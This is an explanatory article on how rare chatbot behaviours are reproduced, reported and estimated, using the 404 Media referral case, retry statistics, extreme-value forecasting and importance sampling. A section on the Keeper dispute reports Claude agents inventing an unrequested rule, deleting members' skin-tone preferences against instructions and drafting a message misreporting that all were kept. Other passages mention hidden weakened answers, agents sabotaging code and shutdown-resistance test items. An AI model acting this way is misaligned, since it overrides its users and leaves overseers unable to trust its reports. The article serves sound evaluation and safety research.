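In October 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was referring people with ordinary technical problems to the site. Its co-founder Jason Koebler had received an email from a man in Russia who had lost an Instagram account holding 13 years of photos. When Koebler asked, the man shared his ChatGPT conversation. He first asked how to get the account back. After several exchanges about Instagram's review process, he asked whether he could email Meta. ChatGPT told him this probably wasn't possible, and eventually recommended contacting Russian and international journalists. It listed several outlets, gave Koebler's address for 404 Media, and wrote the email in English.

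Over several months, 404 Media had received dozens of messages from people seeking tech support. For about two weeks, staff had been asking these people how they found the site. Everyone they asked said an AI chatbot had recommended it, and the staff reviewed a handful of the conversations. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* notes that the site did not estimate how often ChatGPT makes such referrals.

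The shared conversations are good evidence that the referrals happen, but weak evidence that ChatGPT prefers 404 Media, because a newsroom sees only the emails sent to it. Other outlets on the Russian man's list may have been getting just as many. In an earlier case, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill said that ChatGPT had repeatedly told people caught up in conspiracy thinking to contact her, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. That could be the same tendency appearing in another setting, or ChatGPT may just have been matching a reporter to the subject she covers.

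In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice*, AI editor Amanda Caswell tried to reproduce the behaviour by giving ChatGPT three problems: a locked Instagram account, an iPhone stuck in SOS mode and a lost Apple ID. ChatGPT offered troubleshooting advice each time and never mentioned a journalist. Caswell suggested that OpenAI might already have fixed the problem.

Three misses don't support that suggestion. Even if the three prompts were interchangeable, three misses would be compatible with any rate up to 63%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures, but as an invented example, suppose that ChatGPT had a million conversations about such problems while 404 Media received 50 emails, and that one in 20 people told to write did so. The 50 emails would then represent 1,000 referrals, a prevalence of 0.1%, and three tries would miss the behaviour 99.7% of the time.

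The prompts also differed from the original, and the difference probably matters. Caswell asked about being locked out, which usually has a technical remedy. The Russian man's account had been banned by Meta, and he had run out of ways to appeal. Contacting a journalist is more natural advice when the ordinary remedies have failed. In the article, Caswell doesn't give the model version, say whether memory was on, or mention any repeat attempts.

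A fairer test would cut off the Russian man's conversation just before the referral and have ChatGPT generate the next reply 100 times. The tester would count replies that recommended any journalist separately from those that named 404 Media. Zero referrals in 100 replies would put the rate at that point in the conversation below about 3%. Even then, the tester would not know whether OpenAI had changed something or whether the man's account had contributed to the original reply.

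### What an outsider cannot hold fixed

Hidden instructions and stored memory both make it hard to recreate a conversation. A tester can avoid a product's system prompt by using the API, but is then testing a different setting. Users can turn off their own stored memory, but they can't load someone else's. Many people couldn't trigger the "see the below" glitch with memory on, while Nicholls could do it easily and never worked out why.

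The product may also change while people are testing it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes how users traded benchmarks and prompts in spring 2026 to find out why Claude Code seemed worse. Someone comparing answers from February and March could have been comparing two settings of the same product, because Anthropic had lowered the default level of reasoning in between.

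A company may also test a change on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, in which case the retry formula can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change reaches 5% of users and causes a fault in half of their responses. The average rate is 2.5%, so the formula gives a 95% chance of seeing the fault in 120 tries. That is correct if 120 randomly chosen people try once each, but if one person makes all 120 tries, there is a 95% chance that they are outside the group and won't see the fault. A fault that varies between accounts therefore requires many testers, because retries on one account only measure the rate for that account.

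An extreme example of a hidden condition came in June 2026, when Anthropic released the model Fable 5 with safeguards meant to make it less useful for building large AI models. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology openly moved users to a weaker model, but the safeguards on AI development were invisible, so a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 random requests would have only a 26% chance of triggering the safeguards at least once, and could not tell which request had done so. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible.

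A developer's staff can see the prompts, the server logs and the groups into which the company has divided its users, but they may not have permission to read the conversation, as Anthropic's engineers found during the serving faults of 2025. If the company has deleted the conversation or never stored it, nobody can recover the input unless the user has a copy. Even a saved transcript may lack the memories or retrieved web pages that the model received with it. Reproducing a fault therefore often requires cooperation between an outsider who has the exact words of the conversation and staff who can see the conditions in which the model ran.

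### Why a pile of examples can mislead

People can also believe a report too readily. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 contains an odd remark. That gives 100 cases a day, enough to fill a forum thread with genuine screenshots. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be 10,000 cases a day, but the thread would look much the same because people post only the most striking ones. The screenshots show that the odd remarks occur, but they give almost no information about the rate without a count of the uneventful conversations.

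Full logs are much better. VentureBeat reports that in April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, complained that Claude Code had become unreliable for complex engineering and supported this with an analysis of 6,852 session files. An archive that large presumably includes sessions that went well, but it covers only one group's projects, and the work may have become harder over the same period.

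Benchmark scores can mislead if the questions change between runs. TechDefused describes a widely shared result from the testing site BridgeBench that appeared to show Claude's accuracy falling from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks. On tasks that could be compared directly, performance had changed only modestly.

A complaint can be correct even when the evidence for it is weak. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023. OpenAI denied any major changes, and many people then attributed the complaints to fading novelty. Similar complaints about Claude in 2025 led to the discovery of real bugs. Widespread complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they don't identify the cause.

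### The dispute over sabotage by Claude

These problems all arose in a public argument in late November 2026 about whether Claude was sabotaging its users. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) starts with his post and also covers the replies from Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson.

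Other complaints soon followed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, describes one from a pixel artist known as Astropulse. He said that an image model Claude had helped to build was still producing broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, produced clean sprites after 4,000. Arbus objected that the comparison wasn't side by side because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. He asked for session IDs so that Anthropic could look up the conversations. If Arbus is right, Neon had a head start. Even if he is wrong, one attempt by each model isn't enough to distinguish a real difference between them from ordinary variation.

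Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, had stronger evidence. He accused Claude of quietly adding rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone, and of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ. He then posted extracts from work logs, messages and code. According to his timeline, on 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference about looks unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, one of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait", and another had done the same with skin tone. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a review agent said that a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences. In November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included. Keeper says that about 6.5% of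 members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

If the extracts are accurate, Claude's agents disobeyed an instruction and later misreported what they had done, though they didn't hide everything. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, noted that Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that the fix dropped the looks preferences, and that the summary sent for code review mentioned this in one line. Kozloski replied that nobody had asked for the rule, and that people shouldn't have to watch a paid model for such things. The extracts cover only the looks preferences. Kozloski said he was still collecting the logs on the IQ model, so there is much less evidence for that accusation.

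Arbus wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. According to RBC-Ukraine, relaying a TechCrunch report, Arbus said this also happens outside machine-learning research, including in Anthropic's own work. He also confirmed that Anthropic had deliberately limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2, a later model, but denied that the company weakens answers about AI research as it serves them.

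Overcaution fits Keeper's timeline quite well, since one agent invented a rule and other agents then treated it as settled. A plan to hold back competitors fits poorly, because Keeper is a dating service. But overcaution mostly describes what happened. It doesn't explain why Claude made a rule about skin tone rather than, say, height. A likely reason is that training made Claude wary of racial discrimination. If so, Kozloski is right that Claude's values affected his product, even if nobody intended to sabotage it.

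*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) offers another explanation for the researchers' complaints. Developers train models to work without constantly asking questions, so the models make many choices that users never see. In Breunig's experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change several variables at once without saying so. Models from other companies did the same. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. These are one person's observations, but they suggest an ordinary cause for some of the ruined training runs.

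Breunig also observed that people had posted screenshots but no full logs or experiments that others could repeat. On benchmarks, Fable 5.2 does worse at AI development than GLM-5.3, a model with public weights. This result is consistent with the limits Anthropic had announced, but it is not evidence for the separate claim that Claude secretly damages people's code.

The accusation is worth investigating. Anthropic had concealed safeguards five months earlier, and outsiders can't check the company's statement about what it does when serving its models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also presents case studies of frontier models sabotaging code while acting as autonomous agents. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. But this history can't establish what happened in any particular session.

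### Confessions and leading questions

Some of the evidence in the dispute came from questioning models. Schirano said Claude would admit to a mistake but give no explanation. When a user questioned Claude about Keeper, it replied, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," and said it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Kozloski had asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Another developer asked Neon to find where Claude had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon flagged 142 of 413 code changes.

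The value of such an answer $E$ depends on how much more likely it is if there was sabotage, $S$, than if there wasn't:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Breunig says that an angry user can nearly always get an apology, even after the model has made a good choice. If Claude apologises 95% of the time whether its choice was good or bad, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the apology doesn't change the probability that it made a mistake. Asking the model can still be useful when its answer leads to something that can be checked, such as a forgotten instruction hundreds of lines earlier, which would then be the evidence.

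An audit by another model needs a control for the same reason. Kozloski could remove the authors' names from code written by Claude, another model and human programmers, then ask Neon the same question about each sample. If Neon reported "sabotage" in a third of the samples from every source, its reports about Claude's code would be very weak evidence of sabotage.

Repeated experiments could test the rival explanations. A developer could restore Keeper's code to its state on 20 October and give Claude the same instruction 50 times, then do the same with hair colour in place of skin tone. If Claude dropped only skin tone, the subject would be the trigger. For the complaints about research, the developer could give Claude long tasks of equal difficulty, some on building AI models and some on other subjects. If Claude were secretly sabotaging competitors, it should do more damage in the AI tasks.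 If it were overcautious, it should invent rules on any subject, but less often when the user tells it to review and remove rules it made for itself, as Arbus recommends. If its research skills were limited, the quality of certain work should fall, but Claude should still report accurately what it did.

### A report that somebody else can test

A good incident report lets a stranger repeat the test and compare how often the glitch occurs with the reported rate. This table shows an invented example based on the journalist referrals.

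| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | every earlier turn as text, plus custom instructions, files and memories | six turns in Russian, pasted in full; no custom instructions; memory off |
| Version | the exact model name, and the app, API or cloud platform | the model name shown in the ChatGPT web app |
| Time | date, hour and time zone of each attempt | 27 October 2026, 14:00 to 17:00 UTC |
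| Settings | temperature if known, reasoning level, personality, web search and other tools | default personality, web search on |
| Attempts | how many, how many showed the behaviour, and every reply | 100 new conversations; 14 replies recommended a journalist |
| Comparison prompt | the same input with one relevant change, tried equally often | a forgotten password instead of a ban; 0 of 100 |

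The tester should copy the text rather than photograph it, to preserve every space and capital letter, and should fix the number of attempts in advance. Someone who retries until the glitch appears, then reports one success in that many tries, will overstate the rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, the reported rates will average about 4.7%.

The comparison prompt shows whether the suspected trigger matters. If the trigger made no difference, each of the 14 referrals in the example would be equally likely to appear in either set of 100, and all 14 would appear in the ban set less than once in 16,000 such experiments. Without the comparison, 14 referrals in 100 could mean that ChatGPT recommends journalists just as often for other technical problems.

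When the full context is too private to publish, the reporter can replace names and personal details with invented ones and run the test again. If the behaviour still appears at a similar rate, others can work with the edited version. If it disappears, one of the removed details was probably part of the trigger, and the reporter can restore the details one at a time to find out which.

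## Estimating rare behaviour from a small test

Unlike someone checking a reported glitch, a developer testing a candidate model usually has no known prompt to retry, and must decide how many different prompts to send and how many times to repeat each one. The best choice depends on whether a fault is spread evenly over all prompts or concentrated in a few, which its average rate doesn't show.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a fault, and does so half the time. The fault's prevalence is then one in 20,000 responses, the same as if every prompt had a one in 20,000 chance of triggering it.

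### More prompts or more tries

If the developer can afford 1,000 responses and sends 1,000 different prompts once each, the chance of seeing the concentrated fault at least once is

$$1-(1-0.0001\times 0.5)^{1000} \approx 4.9\%$$

If the developer sends 100 prompts ten times each, the ten tries would almost certainly expose a triggering prompt, but the test probably doesn't contain one:

$$1-\big(1-0.0001\times(1-0.5^{10})\big)^{100} \approx 1.0\%$$

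In general, if a share $f$ of prompts trigger a fault with probability $p$, then $k$ prompts with $r$ tries each find it with probability

$$1-\big[1-f\,(1-(1-p)^r)\big]^k$$

The table applies this to three faults with the same prevalence.

| Test of 1,000 responses | 1 prompt in 10,000, half the time | 1 prompt in 100, 0.5% of the time | Every prompt, 0.005% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
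| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 1.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.9% |

Using more prompts is never worse if new prompts cost nothing and come from the same source. But even the widest of these tests is weak. It would take about 60,000 different prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing any of these faults at least once. If 1,000 prompts are tried once each and no fault appears, the $3/n$ rule only puts the prevalence below 0.3%, which is 60 times its true value here.

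Repetition also makes the estimated average less precise, because tries on the same prompt tend to agree with one another. Compared with the same number of single tries, it multiplies the variance by

$$1+(r-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two tries on the same prompt. For the concentrated fault $\rho$ is about 0.5, so ten tries on each of 100 prompts give a variance 5.5 times as large. The 1,000 responses are then worth only about 180 independent ones.

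Running each prompt several times is worthwhile when prompts are expensive to prepare, as when a test needs a long conversation or a working software project. Suppose preparing a prompt costs as much as generating 20 responses, and triggering prompts produce the fault 10% of the time. For the same money, trying each prompt 15 times will expose nearly five times as many triggering prompts as trying each one once.

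Repeating a prompt that has just produced a fault can also show whether the fault is concentrated in certain prompts or spread evenly across them, which the average rate cannot show. In twenty more tries, the concentrated fault would appear about ten times, while the evenly spread one would almost certainly not appear at all.

Some prompts are worth testing many times because people will repeat them on purpose. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose only to 63.9%, so testing one answer per request did not show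 the difference between the two models. Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Those later figures depend heavily on the grader, an AI model that labelled each response. If each prompt is tried 10,000 times, a grader that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response as harmful for 63% of perfectly safe prompts. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Anyone who repeats prompts thousands of times needs to read the flagged responses, or at least a sample of them.

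### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use repetition, or its equivalent, to learn more from a small test. They distinguish three quantities a developer might want to know about $n$ prompts in deployment. Let $p(x_i)$ be the elicitation probability of prompt $x_i$.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts:

$$\max_{i\le n}\, p(x_i)$$

The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$:

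$$P_{x}\big[p(x) > \tau\big]$$

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour when each prompt gets one response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

For 100,000 prompts, the concentrated and evenly spread faults compare as follows.

| Measure | Half the time on 1 prompt in 10,000 | 0.005% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
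| Behaviour frequency, with a threshold of 0.3 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Aggregate risk matters most when a single bad response would be a disaster. It is nearly useless for a harmless fixation with goblins, because at least one of 100,000 responses will mention a goblin whatever the developer does. For a fixation like this, worst-query risk and behaviour frequency are more useful, because they show whether some users will see goblins every time they ask.

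### From ten scores to a forecast

A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no bad responses at all, yet some of those prompts will have come closer than others. One might have an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the next 0.0004. Jones and colleagues measure how quickly the highest probabilities climb as one looks at rarer prompts, and assume the climb continues. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt, by sampling many responses or by reading the model's token probabilities.
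2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate $S(\psi)$, the share of all prompts that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, through the ten points. Higher scores are rarer, so the slope $a$ is negative.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed.

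The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 0.5 has a score of 0.37 and 0.9 has a score of 2.25. As $p$ approaches 1 the score rises without limit, so a line never gives a probability above 1, however far it is extended.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of $S$ is close to a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to belong to this family by analogy with training. A model's loss falls regularly as computing power grows, and searching more prompts is a little like training for longer. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but only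 the tests can show whether it works.

Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so putting $Q(n)$ into the fitted line gives

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The left side equals $-\log n$. Solving for $Q(n)$ gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and the forecast probability is $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$. Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of $b$ reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give it correctly.

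For example, suppose the fitted slope is −6 and one prompt in 1,000 reaches a probability of 0.001. Its score is −1.93, and the line passes through that point if $b$ is −18.50. For 100,000 prompts, $\log n$ is 11.51, so

$$Q(100{,}000) = -\frac{11.51-18.50}{-6} \approx -1.17$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.04. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would be about 40 times as likely to produce the behaviour as the most dangerous in 1,000. With the sign as printed, the answer would be 0.99, and the formula would not even return 0.001 for 1,000 prompts. The error is probably a misprint, since forecasts made that way could hardly have done as well as the published ones.

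The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which the developer estimates from only ten points. The table starts from the same 0.001 at 1,000 prompts.

| Slope | Forecast for 100,000 prompts | Forecast for a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| −6 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| −8 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The prompts on each topic tried to draw out one piece of information. They then calculated the probability that the target model would answer with one specific sentence containing that information. This calculation takes a single pass through the network, whereas estimating the probability by sampling would take thousands of responses. The target models were Claude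 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers tested on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

For comparison, they extrapolated from a normal distribution fitted to all the test scores, which they call the log-normal method. The errors below are average distances between forecast and truth in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

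| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. Larger tests, with 1,000 prompts, reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten, depending on the size of the deployment.

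The direction of the errors also matters, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the log-normal method. The log-normal method does badly because it relies on typical prompts, which contain little information about the extreme ones.

A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to what a developer would need to forecast a fixation. They counted a response if a certain keyword appeared anywhere in it, much as a developer might count responses containing "goblin". They sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 500 per prompt for topics where the keyword rarely appeared. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error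 of 0.47, a factor of three. When no test prompt reached a probability of 0.5 but some later prompt did, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 three-quarters of the time. The experiment took at least a million responses, though much of that sampling was for checking the forecasts.

Another test varied the system prompt, as an operator or a personality setting would. The team generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in various fields and tones, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. On single questions, the forecast of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When the team combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

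The forecasts were also used to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should use many prompts written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the real difference between the options was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

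### Where the straight line fails

The calculation assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but they did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. They can differ because users may find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

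Even when a test draws from the right distribution, a small sample can miss the prompts that matter. One in 10,000 prompts triggers the concentrated fault from the start of this section, so a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores come from prompts unrelated to the fault, and extending a line through those scores won't predict it. The method works when prompts range gradually from safe to dangerous, but a trigger such as a particular phrase or setting may produce a sudden jump.

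Schwarzer and Niekum found this kind of failure on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, they randomly chose 250 messages to make the forecast and 2,050 to check it, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that example to show a large error, but both groups of messages came from the same pool, and the second was only about eight times as large as the first. By comparison, a deployment of a billion prompts is a million times as large as a test of 1,000.

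Forecasts can be too high even when the tail really is straight. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 test scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true figure is closer to one in 1,800. The method places the tenth-highest score almost correctly, so the top of the line is slightly misplaced, and extending the line magnifies the error. This bias probably contributes to the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. It does little to offset the much larger underestimate that can occur when a trigger is missing from the sample.

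They propose fine-tuning the model by repeatedly making a forecast from a small set of inputs, comparing it with the results on a large set, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error on new inputs by factors of 14 to 60. The improvement on the toxic messages was smaller, with a median factor of 3.3 for Qwen3-0.6B. This training also needs a large and varied set of inputs, and a trigger missing from that set would remain a problem.

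A developer can reduce the risk by testing known settings separately. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses, so a random test of 1,000 responses would have contained about 25 from it. Those 25 could have included all ten of the highest scores, and the line fitted to those scores would then have described only the Nerdy users. A test of 100 would have contained two or three Nerdy responses, so the top ten would have included ordinary responses too, and the line would have described neither group. Testing each personality separately avoids this, but developers can only do so for conditions they have thought to list.

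Developers must also have thought to look for the behaviour. Step 1 requires a grader that can detect it in a response, and before GPT-5.1 nobody at OpenAI had a reason to write one for goblins. Storing the responses reduces this problem, because a developer who later learns of a new fault can check the old responses for it without running the model again.

Finally, the test must already contain a measurable tail, meaning some prompts that produce the behaviour often enough to detect. A hundred tries on a prompt can't distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero, and a prompt with an estimated probability of zero has a score of minus infinity. Drawing a line through ten points therefore requires at least ten prompts that each produce the behaviour at least once. If the fault is evenly spread, every prompt has the same probability, so there is no tail to extend and counting over many prompts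 is the better method.

### Making the behaviour common on purpose

Importance sampling gets round the shortage of examples by drawing responses from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correcting for the alteration. If the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the altered one with probability $q(y \mid x)$, and $B(y)$ is 1 for a bad response and 0 otherwise, then $k$ responses from the altered model give the estimate

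$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,B(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses and the altered model misbehaves half the time. In 500 responses from the altered model, about 250 are bad. If the original model was 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those 250, each is given a weight of 0.0002, and the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the tester had drawn the 500 responses from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no bad responses.

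Angell and colleagues built the altered model by steering, which adds a direction to the network's internal activations. They found a direction associated with harmful answers and searched for settings that kept the steered model close to the original. One setting steers only the first few tokens and lets the original model finish the response. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested on 20 leading questions, and the reduction in responses was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

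A developer could estimate how often a model mentions goblins the same way, by steering the model towards them and using its responses to calculate the rate for the unsteered model. This requires the steered model to misbehave as the original does. If the original mentions goblins in metaphors while the steered one writes fairy tales about them, the samples will contain few goblin metaphors and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

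This method estimates the probability that a single prompt will elicit the behaviour, and that probability can be very different for a similar prompt. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 15 in 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording another raised it from about one in ten million to 28 in 100. These figures come from the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so they exaggerate the typical effect, but they are a strong reason to test more wordings before running more tries of any one.

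The team then combined its estimates with extreme value theory, using 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were close. The test was easy, though, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both groups.

Importance sampling can also change which prompts the tester sends. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to benchmarks that models almost always pass. A program uses a small number of runs to learn which inputs tend to cause failures, draws more of those inputs, and reweights the results. The estimates had a relative standard error of about 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. At a failure rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to reach that precision. The program can only concentrate on types of failure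 it has already encountered, so it may also miss an isolated trigger.

### Events too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has studied the harder problem of estimating probabilities without necessarily finding a single example. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. They choose a distribution of prompts $D$ and a token $t$, and ask how often the model $M$ would rank that token first:

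$$P_{x\sim D}\big[M(x)=t\big]$$

One study used tiny models of one, two and four layers so that it could measure the true probabilities by brute force, with more than four billion runs for each combination of model and prompt distribution. It tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With that few runs, plain sampling would usually not have produced the token at all.

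Two of the methods use importance sampling, searching for prompts that make the token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, extrapolates from the network's activations. It records the final activation for each of $n$ random prompts and splits it into two parts, one along a direction that favours the token and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 become more than four billion. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

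The search methods were more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a prompt that produces the behaviour. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that yields a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy if one treats the output as random. The secret trigger of a planted backdoor is similarly hard to find, but nobody has shown that extrapolation would reveal such a backdoor in a full-sized chatbot. The experiments covered only single output tokens at temperature zero, with prompts whose tokens were chosen independently.

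Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe characteristic errors in both approaches in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, search often finds no working prompt and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu propose a third method that approaches the rare event in stages. The best estimator depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could win because it tended to overestimate. A developer would probably accept that bias when testing for instructions on making a weapon, but for a verbal tic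 it might delay a release unnecessarily.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also work in stages, but need only a model's replies, so they could test commercial products. They looked for replies that run on for 20,000 tokens or more. Their program sends 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It makes small changes to those prompts, retaining only versions whose replies are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each such stage represents a tenth of the one before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, about a third of the prompts in the fourth set passed 20,000 tokens, which gives

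$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.335 \approx 0.0003$$

The estimate took 3,700 requests. It was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In nearly all of the model's overlong replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and left no visible text.

The program needs a behaviour that varies by degree, so that it can tell which prompts are getting closer to producing it. Length is ideal. A yes-or-no measure, such as whether a reply mentions goblins, doesn't show which prompts are getting closer, but a developer could use the number of mentions or the elicitation probability instead.

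The prompts were also very unlike ordinary questions. The program builds them from strings of 40 tokens chosen by a random process based on a small model's vocabulary, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. Changing the small model could alter the estimate up to a hundredfold. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B produced more than 20,000 tokens with probability 0.305 on strings built from its own vocabulary, and 0.018 on strings built from that of Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against treating them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Estimating that requires prompts like the ones people send.

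## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

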